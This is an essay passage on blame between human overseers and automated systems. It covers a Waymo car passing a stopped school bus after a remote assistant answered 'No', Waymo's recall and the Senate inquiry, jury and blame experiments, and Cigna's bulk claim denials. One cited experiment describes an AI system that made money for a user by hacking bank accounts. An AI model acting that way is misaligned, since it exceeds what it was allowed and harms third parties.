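Unlike George McGee, who could have looked up and seen the road, a remote assistant for a driverless car sees only what the system sends. The assistant usually answers within seconds, then moves on to a request from another car. On 12 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Its system sent an assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Federal investigators have published the question and the answer, but not what the assistant saw.

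### The stop on East Oltorf Street

The fullest public account is the NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March 2026, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop.

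The empty, eastbound Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo system sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

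Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars led the system to send its question. That is plausible, but the NTSB did not say so. The NTSB also gave no times for the question or the reply, so the public can't tell how long the agent took to answer.

### How the answer became "human error"

Two days after the preliminary report came out, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline was wrong, since the NTSB had not yet established the probable cause, as the article itself explained. Other outlets were more careful. Shepardson's headline for Reuters attributed the violation to the robotaxis, and Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) named only the company.

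The phrase is true in the sense that a person did give a wrong answer. But the agent's reply was the only step in the decision that the NTSB could report in a single word. The NTSB published nothing comparable about the software, such as the probability it assigned to the signals being on. The paraphrased exchange from the Air India cockpit similarly left readers with incomplete information.

The agent has faced little public blame. The NTSB did not name the agent, and police in Austin and Atlanta cited Waymo for the bus violations, according to Education Week (2026). Consequences are more likely to come from Waymo. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company wrote that it "imposes instant decertification for mistakes" and requires retraining before an agent returns to live work. Markey's office published the letter in one file with other companies' replies, including Interiano's *Aurora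 Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Retraining is compatible with a just culture policy, but instant decertification penalizes the agent before anyone has asked whether the prompt or the picture was at fault. Waymo has not said publicly what happened to this agent.

### What the agent had to work with

If the agent had a clear view of the bus, the answer was a real lapse. The facts needed to decide that are missing.

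| Not public | What Waymo has said about its agents in general | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The images the agent saw | Nothing specific to this request | A blocked view, or a still taken between flashes, could hide the lights |
| The delay on the connection | Median of 150 milliseconds one way for US centres | A long delay could show the agent an outdated scene |
| The time allowed | Replies take "a matter of seconds" on average; managers measure correctness and handling time | An agent under time pressure may not look twice |
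| The workload that morning | About 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars | A queue of requests would encourage quick answers |
| The agent's training | Agents pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months | The test may not have covered a case like this one |

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that a slow connection misled the agent. This seems unlikely at Waymo's usual connection speeds. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed the right answer.

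The prompt's wording is a better candidate. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" is correct if either part is false. The reply doesn't show which part the agent got wrong. The prompt also did not mention stop arms, and Waymo has not said whether the agent could answer "unsure".

It is hard to judge workload from the staffing figures in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) alone, because agents respond to requests and do not watch particular cars. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. If every ride produced one request, each of the 70 agents would receive one about every 106 seconds, day and night. The real rate could be far higher or lower, and Waymo treats it as a trade secret. An average would also hide peaks in demand. During a power outage in December 2025, cars sent so many requests about dark traffic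 lights that a backlog delayed some replies, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS. There is no public evidence of a backlog on the morning of the Austin incident.

Waymo also wrote in its letter that its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. An agent could reasonably come to feel that any single answer rarely matters, which encourages complacency.

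Waymo could run a fair substitution test without much extra work. It already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could show the same prompt and images to 50 trained agents under the same time pressure. If many of them also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly with the prompt, the images or the training.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo says its system can reject an agent's advice. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned gave such assurances, but the office argued that the Austin incident casts doubt on them.

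The safeguard may have worked as designed without preventing the violation. Waymo's letter gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The sensors could detect the cyclist, so the system had a basis for waiting that didn't depend on the agent. In Austin, the agent was answering a factual question from the system. The sensors could still have stopped the car from hitting a child, but the system could not determine from a clear path whether the law required the car to stay put.

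The system record would show how confident the software was before and after the reply. If it had rated active signals as likely, one "No" should not have overridden that rating. If it was uncertain, the problem began with its perception, since the bus was showing flashing lights and two stop arms in good weather. Waymo also chose to let the car proceed on a single answer. Getting a second opinion would have taken a few more seconds and delayed no passenger, but doing so for every request would require more staff.

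In an earlier case, in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses that case to argue that a system that accepts bad advice is at fault for accepting it, and that the manufacturer should be held responsible for the result. He warns that blaming assistants instead would make them moral crumple zones. But he also wants the law to allow negligent or reckless assistants to be held liable, because he thinks calling their decisions "advice" could leave nobody accountable.

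Waymo's position supports the first part of his argument. The company insists that its software makes all the driving decisions, so it can't easily blame an agent's mistake for its car breaking the law, and it hasn't publicly tried to. In its comment on the preliminary report, Waymo said it appreciated the NTSB's work.

### The violations before and after

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the agent's answer.

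| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo broadly deploys the software release that it later recalls |
| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta stops, then drives around a school bus near students who are getting off |
| 17 October | NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
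| 12 January 2026 | The agent answers "No" |
| 14 January | Another Waymo incident involves an Austin bus on a special-needs route |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes an Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall fixed the problem |

The Atlanta details come from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo explained the cause of the autumn violations in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault. Its explanation did not involve remote assistance.

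So a Waymo car could stop for a bus and then pass it without any human mistake. An explanation that blames only one careless agent therefore leaves out most of the known history, though this history does not show that the same fault occurred in January, when the cars had the new software.

By late 2025 the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five incidents in November came after Waymo's software changes. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo installed it gradually. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused. If Waymo had agreed, the car would probably not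 have met a school bus at 7:55 on a Monday morning, and the agent would never have received the question.

Waymo says in its defence that its cars have not hit anyone in these incidents and that, after the update, they handled school buses better than human drivers do. Human drivers set a low standard, as the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street show. They account for most of the thousands of violations the district has recorded, but they also drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse. A proper comparison would require counting how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

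NHTSA found that most of the violations it identified happened after Waymo finished its software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator's new query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine the fix and the causes of the later violations. The total number of violations is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

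The most useful number for the agent in Michigan would be how many of these later violations followed a wrong answer from remote assistance. Several wrong answers from different agents would suggest a problem with the design of the job.

### What the companies told the Senate

Markey had written to seven self-driving companies on 3 February 2026. Among other things, he asked them to report every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, and to explain how they logged it.

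| Company | What it says it records | Its answer on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session, linked to the worker's user ID | Describes no events; says workers only advise |
| May Mobility | Agents' proposals, in the vehicle log; their screens throughout each shift | Withheld as confidential |
| Motional | Remote interactions | No crash or near miss |
| Nuro | Remote interactions, in "detailed" logs | No specific answer |
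| Tesla | All remote actions | No answer; cites trade secrets |
| Waymo | Every interaction, in proprietary databases | Withheld as confidential |
| Zoox | All workers' inputs | Refers to its public crash reports |

Most of these descriptions concern what the worker did. May Mobility's screen recordings would also preserve what the worker saw, and Aurora's session recordings might. It is unclear from Waymo's description whether its records would. Waymo commissioned an outside audit of its remote assistance programme in 2025 (Waymo, 2025), but an audit of policies and training cannot show why a worker gave a particular answer months later.

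Waymo's reply, sent on 17 February, did not mention the Austin incident, which had happened five weeks earlier. The NTSB disclosed the agent's answer two weeks later. Federal rules restrict what parties to an NTSB investigation can release, which may have limited what Waymo could say. But Waymo said it was withholding incident logs, operating manuals and staffing ratios because competitors could use them.

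The public crash reports that Zoox and May Mobility cited would not include the Austin incident, because no crash occurred. The public knows about the incident largely because the school district had cameras on its buses and reported what they filmed.

Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene. It also criticised Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The agent in this case was in Michigan, so that criticism does not help explain the error, though it may be a reasonable concern about the service as a whole.

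The NTSB has since added the March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). It had published no final report by early December 2026, and Koopman expected one to take 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January. The board could still name the agent's answer as the probable cause and list Waymo's decisions as contributing factors, much as it did with the driver and Uber in Tempe.

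## Experiments on recordings, takeovers and blame

Experimenters can test what affects blame by giving several groups of people the same incident, changing one detail between groups and comparing their judgments. This can't establish whether the public would have blamed Uber more for the Tempe crash without the cabin video, but it is the closest available test. In the studies below, the detail is usually the camera angle, the kind of driver who erred or the advice an AI gave. Most participants were members of the public, and each judged a short film or written case alone.

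### Camera angle and visual salience

Research on camera angles began with police interrogations. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues showed people confessions filmed from different positions. Korva, Bennell and colleagues summarise the results in *What do you see?* (2022). Viewers thought a confession more voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect than when it showed only the officer or both people. Warning viewers about the effect did not remove it, and it influenced experienced judges too. Lassiter's remedy was an "equal-focus" camera, which gives the suspect and the officer the same prominence so that viewers are more likely to notice any pressure.

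The usual explanation is visual salience, or how much something stands out visually. Observers tend to treat whatever holds their attention as the cause of what happens. A cabin camera resembles the suspect-only camera because it films the driver but not what the machine is doing.

In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) tested whether salience also affects judgments of intent. A police body camera points outward from the officer's chest and shows little of the officer, while a dash camera films the officer from outside. Across eight experiments, 2,119 participants watched silent footage from one angle or the other and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person had acted intentionally.

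| Experiment | People | Footage | Body camera | Dash camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Real police incidents | 5.10 | 5.61 |
| 2 | 105 | One man bumps into another (staged) | 2.66 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 220 | One woman bumps into another (staged) | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 348 | Real incidents; half the viewers imagine the officer's thoughts | 5.12–5.26 | 5.82–5.94 |
| 5 | 260 | Real incidents; half the viewers read that an innocent person was hurt | 5.39–5.50 | 5.73–5.86 |
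| 6 | 308 | Staged deliberate acts, such as kicking over a bin | 4.97 | 6.40 |
| 7 | 425 | The same deliberate acts | 5.42 | 6.61 |
| 8 | 203 | Real traffic incident, with the police report | 3.09 | 3.63 |

Experiments 4 and 5 tested a rival explanation, that body-camera footage makes viewers take the wearer's side. If it does, asking all viewers to imagine the officer's thoughts should have narrowed the gap, and a worse outcome should have widened it. Neither change had a significant effect.

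Salience explained the ratings better. In experiment 6, some viewers saw body-camera footage that included the wearer's arms or feet, and their average rating was higher, at 6.46, about the same as for the dash camera. In experiment 7, the researchers added the wearer's name and photograph to footage that didn't show the body, which barely changed the rating (5.48). So seeing the person move seems to matter more than knowing who it is. Across all 26 videos, the share of time the person was on screen predicted the ratings, and the type of camera made no significant difference beyond that.

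The actors in experiments 6 and 7 acted on purpose, so viewers who could see them judged them more accurately. Filming people therefore doesn't always make viewers unfair to them. Either camera angle can mislead, and which one is fairer depends on what happened.

Experiment 8 comes closest to comparing footage with the same facts in writing. All 203 participants were eligible for jury duty in Illinois and read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a stopped car. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. One group read only the report, and the other two groups also watched the video, each from one of the two angles.

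| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dash camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of intent (1 to 7) | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Would indict for battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |

Video from either angle made the officer's act look more deliberate, but it did not make people more willing to charge him. Turner and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that people who only read the report may have imagined something different from what the video showed. The effect of video went in both directions depending on the question, which does not fit well with the view that footage generally increases blame.

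Other studies of camera angle have also had mixed results. Korva and colleagues showed 330 Canadian students a staged arrest in which a man pulls away from an officer, falls and has a seizure. The students saw it from a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three. The angle had no direct effect on whether they thought the force was reasonable or how threatening people looked to them. Their attitudes towards the police affected how they judged the footage from some angles, but not from the body camera. The study did not ask about intent, which may explain part of the difference.

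The same paper reviews an experiment by Boivin and colleagues in which police candidates who watched body-camera footage were more likely to say that the officer had fired too early. Jones and colleagues found instead that body-camera footage favoured the officer, but people who watched both body-camera and surveillance footage judged him about the same as people who watched only the surveillance footage. A second angle may therefore correct some of the bias, even though a warning does not.

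### Blame after a machine hands over control

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied what happens when a machine passes control to a person and something then goes wrong. He uses "fumble bias" to mean the tendency to put most of the blame on the person who received control, even when that person had little chance of succeeding.

In his first study, 30 Americans each read 16 short reports of accidents that happened after an AI had been driving and had told the human to take over. The reports differed in how often the driver normally got to drive, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handover the accident happened. Participants assigned fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's) to 100 (definitely the AI's), and their answers averaged 12.5. Two more groups of 30 used the same scale with a different party in place of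 the AI. The average was 12.5 when that party was the AI's developers and 15.4 when it was the company.

Some of this blame may be fair, because in certain reports the driver had been at the wheel for half an hour or more, plenty of time to take charge of a car. But in the first study the average stayed below 28 for every report, including those in which the accident happened within moments. A fourth group, of 35 people, answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability and proximate cause (roughly, a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it). Their answers hardly differed across the four terms. If real jurors also treat these ideas as the same, a judge's careful definitions may have less effect than lawyers hope.

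No report in the car study described one human handing over to another, so people might simply have been blaming whoever was driving last. Avery therefore ran a second study, on bail. He gave 130 people the case of a 26-year-old Black man whose bail a judge had set at $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. Both versions made clear that the judge had to review the case and was ultimately responsible.

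On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), answers averaged 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the nine-point difference is the better estimate of fumble bias, and it is much smaller than the car results suggest.

Avery attributes the effect to people looking for someone capable of moral judgment. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more of the fault to those they rated higher. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* explains a similar effect differently. Its four studies, with 1,801 people in total, described harmful mistakes in bank lending. Participants held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the human's teammate was an AI instead of another person,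 even when they imagined being that human.

These researchers found that perceived autonomy explained the effect, while beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not. People saw the AI as constrained by its instructions, so they looked to the person who seemed free to question it. If autonomy is what matters, people may blame AI agents more as companies give these agents more freedom, even if nobody comes to think of them as moral beings. The lending studies were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their analysis in advance, so other teams should repeat them.

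Avery also tried to reduce the bias. He gave 80 new participants the AI version of the bail case, and half also read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. Reading this moved the average from 38.3 to 49.4, close to equal fault. However, the text stated plainly that handovers set people up for failure, which comes close to telling participants what to answer. Opinions also varied more among those who had read about the research. Avery suggests some of them may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in this position tend to do badly.

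### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In Tempe both the software and the driver failed to prevent the crash. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied how people divide blame when both fail. They asked 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct errors, either of which could be a human or a machine. In one scenario the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both had erred. The table gives average ratings of blame and causal responsibility combined, out of 100.

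| Main driver and second driver | Main driver's rating | Second driver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed a machine 10 to 15 points less when it shared the car with a person than when it did the same job alongside another machine. When only the second driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would not have hit, they gave a human a blame score of 87 and a machine 84, so they were not reluctant to blame machines in general. Low expectations of the car do not explain the result either, because people rated humans and machines as about equally competent.

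The human's score, though, was nearly the same for supervising a machine (73) as for supervising another human (74). A second study, with 779 people, similarly found that drivers who shared control scored slightly lower (70 and 73) than someone driving an ordinary car alone (76). These results fit rather poorly with Elish's picture of a person who absorbs a machine's blame, because participants blamed the machine less without shifting most of that blame to anyone else.

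The distinction matters less in a lawsuit where the shares of fault must add up to 100 percent. If jurors blame the machine less, the person's share rises even though nobody thinks worse of the person. If the ratings in the table were converted to shares, a human supervisor would bear about 56 percent of the fault and the machine 44 percent.

A third study, with 973 people, used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The difference between humans and machines disappeared in these dilemmas, so it may depend on both drivers making a clear mistake.

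Several other findings limit how far the pattern extends. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. The participants blamed the AI more than the user. This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' results, because the user had made no obvious mistake and had no warning to act on.

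Zhai and colleagues found that people hold humans less responsible as cars become more automated, partly because the human seems to have less control, according to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026). But people may misjudge how much control a driver has. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) report in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

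### When the log shows that the AI was right

A record of what the machine advised can help an overseer or hurt one. The radiology researchers Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,334 mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases, in which a patient or family sued a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The percentages who sided with the patient come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

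| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct flag from the AI raised the share who sided with the patient by almost 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, this gave the radiologist no significant protection. A hospital's logs of its AI's output can therefore seriously damage the defense of a radiologist who disagreed with the AI, but do less to help one who agreed.

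The jurors may have been fair. Dismissing a correct warning can be worse than missing something without one, because the warning gave the radiologist an extra reason to look again. But the jurors knew this flag was right, so they had the same hindsight as anyone replaying Marta's log.

Disclosing the AI's error rate shows jurors how uncertain a flag was at the time. When they learned that half of all flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell by 24 percentage points. The researchers think people become more sympathetic when they remember that AI makes mistakes. But a 50 percent false-alarm rate means that half of the flagged patients have an abnormality, which is a strong reason to look again. Jurors may have focused on how often the AI was wrong and overlooked how serious a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed would be.

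The other disclosure may work for a different reason. If an AI that is wrong about only 1 percent of the scans it clears also missed this bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. In the cancer case, both disclosures lowered the figure by only six or seven points. With roughly 130 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Disagreeing with an AI can look bad in oncology as well as radiology. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a case in which a chemotherapy dose harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same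 decision.

Among 1,202 American laypeople, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's score by about 0.4 points when the treatment and the harm were identical. A doctor who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had advised it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the scores were 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it.

The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians rated the non-standard dose about three-quarters of a point lower when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice than when the AI had recommended it. Their ratings of the standard dose did not differ significantly. Expertise therefore does not reliably remove the effect, though the physicians came from only four university hospitals. Among 1,358 German laypeople, the difference was significant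 for the standard dose but not for the non-standard one.

The American results are less likely to be a fluke because they match what Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found with 2,000 adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. One weakness is that Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, whereas real jurors who stop paying attention generally stay on the jury.

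### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

If disagreeing with an AI makes a radiologist look careless, evidence of independent work might reduce the blame. Bernstein's team tested this in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, using the brain-bleed case again with 282 new participants. The AI flagged the scan in both versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. After every reading the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and in both versions the patient received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered permanent brain damage.

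Of the jurors, 106 of 142 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) after the double reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient, but the figure calculated from these counts is about 41 percent. The double-reading result is close to the 56.3 percent from the earlier experiment without any AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also notes. Double reading seems to have removed most or all of the added blame for disagreeing with the AI.

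The design cannot show why, since jurors may have valued the extra reading or cared that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. A third version with two readings after the AI's flag would separate these explanations. The team also has not tested whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

A radiologist gets this benefit only if jurors learn about the first reading. If the log keeps only the final report and the AI's flag, a radiologist who carefully read the images twice would look like one who dismissed the warning after a quick look.

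Baird points out that if radiologists expect juries to punish them for disagreeing with the AI, they have a reason to go along with flags they think are wrong, and patients then face unnecessary scans and anxiety. Radiologists who are afraid to disagree would also provide little protection against the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of having them check it.

### How overseers judge their own responsibility

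The experiments so far mostly concern how people judge others, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked overseers about themselves. Their 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. In each video something went wrong, an alarm sounded and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

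The AI's restrictions never removed the correct action in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The one-action group also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups, so the one-action group felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible.

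On the tenth flight, no participant could have saved the drone, whether they had one action available or six, but those with a choice still felt more responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this with "pseudo-choices", options that make an overseer feel in control without giving them any real ability to prevent harm.

Participants who were offered only one action rejected it in only about 3 percent of flights, so an approval log would show them authorising almost everything. A manager could take that as willing agreement unless the log also recorded how many actions the screen had offered.

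The drone study's findings fit the lending studies fairly well. In the lending studies, people took more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI, because they saw themselves as the one who was free to decide. In the drone study, people took less responsibility when the AI had left them almost nothing to decide. But feeling responsible is not the same as deserving blame. The drone was also simulated, and the participants were not trained overseers who could lose a job or face a lawsuit over the crash.

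### Real juries and cabin video

None of these studies used a real jury. Turner and colleagues came closest by simulating grand juries, drawing 16 people's answers at random 1,000 times for each version of the case. The simulated juries were less likely to send the officer to trial after body-camera footage, but their members never discussed the case, and discussion might correct a first impression or strengthen it. Jurors in a real trial also hear days of testimony about the machine. In the Key Largo case, they assigned Tesla a third of the fault. Avery's participants, who read only a few sentences about each accident, rated the company's fault at about 15 on a scale where 100 meant definitely at fault. The cases and measures differ too much for a proper comparison, but the gap suggests that short written cases may exaggerate the bias against drivers.

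None of the studies showed participants cabin video of someone supervising an automated system. The evidence about salience comes from footage of police officers and suspects, whose actions viewers could see. Overseers often fail by not acting, for example by not looking up or not pressing a brake, and nobody knows whether salience has the same effect in those cases.

This would not be especially hard to test. Researchers could show one group the cabin video, give a second a written account, and show a third the video beside a display of what the car had detected. Turner and colleagues aimed for roughly 100 people per group, a reasonable starting point. Participants would need to judge whether the driver took reasonable care, because nobody accused Vasquez of hitting Herzberg on purpose.

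## Cigna's doctors and the records of their review times

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed more than 300,000 refusals to pay, spending a reported average of 1.2 seconds on each. Most of the criticism was of Cigna, and the patients who went to court sued the company rather than its doctors, even though such a figure could make the doctors look careless, as Marta's nine seconds made her look. Part of the explanation is that the leaked records covered much more than one person's clicks.

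### How PxDx worked

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment that it considers medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review such refusals, so insurers employ doctors called medical directors. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, broke the news about Cigna's reviews with The Capitol Forum in March 2023. It reported that a nurse would typically screen a claim before a medical director reviewed it. Processing a refusal this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests.

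Cigna changed that calculation with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who had helped build something similar at UnitedHealthcare, led the team that developed it more than a decade ago. The process had four steps:

1. Muney's team listed the diagnoses that justified each test or procedure.
2. When a bill arrived, software compared its procedure and diagnosis codes with the list.
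3. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed a whole batch electronically.

Former employees said the doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

In a rebuttal on its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. There is no evidence that it used machine learning, but a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and the judge in the California lawsuit called it one.

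Cigna also says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, after the patient has been treated, and that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims. If that rate held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims, and Cigna paid about 4.7 million of them without a doctor's review. That supports Cigna's argument that the system speeds up payment.

Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said the company had previously paid all of those claims, which would make the 94 percent less impressive. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time it paid for every such test without review. Cigna added the test after estimating in an internal presentation that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year, while creating "a negative customer experience".

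ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. The test had shown that he was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that the story left out the diagnosis codes the patient's doctor had submitted. The objection is fair, because without the codes nobody can tell whether the software applied its list correctly. The appeal also shows that a slower review is not always better, since the second doctor consulted the patient's records and still denied the claim.

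### What an average of 1.2 seconds proves

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so all the denials took less than a third of one doctor's working hours for that period.

The average does not show how the doctors divided their time. The remark about 50 claims in ten seconds suggests a fifth of a second per claim. If doctors spent that long on 99 percent of the claims, they could have spent 100 seconds on each of the rest and still averaged 1.2. But they could not have spent 30 seconds or more on over 4 percent of the claims, because those claims alone would have taken more than the 100 hours.

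The same reasoning gives a maximum time per claim for each doctor. ProPublica published the totals of three medical directors for January and February 2022, probably the same two months that the average covers. The table shows each doctor's maximum, which assumes that the doctor used all 100 hours and everyone else took no time. The last row is a hypothetical doctor with few PxDx cases.

| Denials signed in two months | Most time possible per claim, on average |
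|---|---|
| 121,000 | 3 seconds |
| More than 80,000 | 4.5 seconds |
| More than 63,000 | 5.7 seconds |
| 500 (hypothetical) | 12 minutes |

If the figures are right, none of the three busiest doctors could have studied most of the claims they signed. The company-wide average is almost no evidence of how a doctor with a few hundred cases reviewed them. Judging that would require the doctor's own review times.

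All of this depends on how Cigna measured the time, which ProPublica did not explain. If the clock ran only while the signing screen was open, it would miss anything a doctor had read beforehand. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the California case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not offer another. Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

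Cigna's best argument is that the careful medical thinking happened earlier, when it wrote the coverage policies. A doctor who already knows that Cigna covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses can quickly see that a claim's diagnosis code is not among them. If that is all the job involved, a short review time isn't evidence of carelessness.

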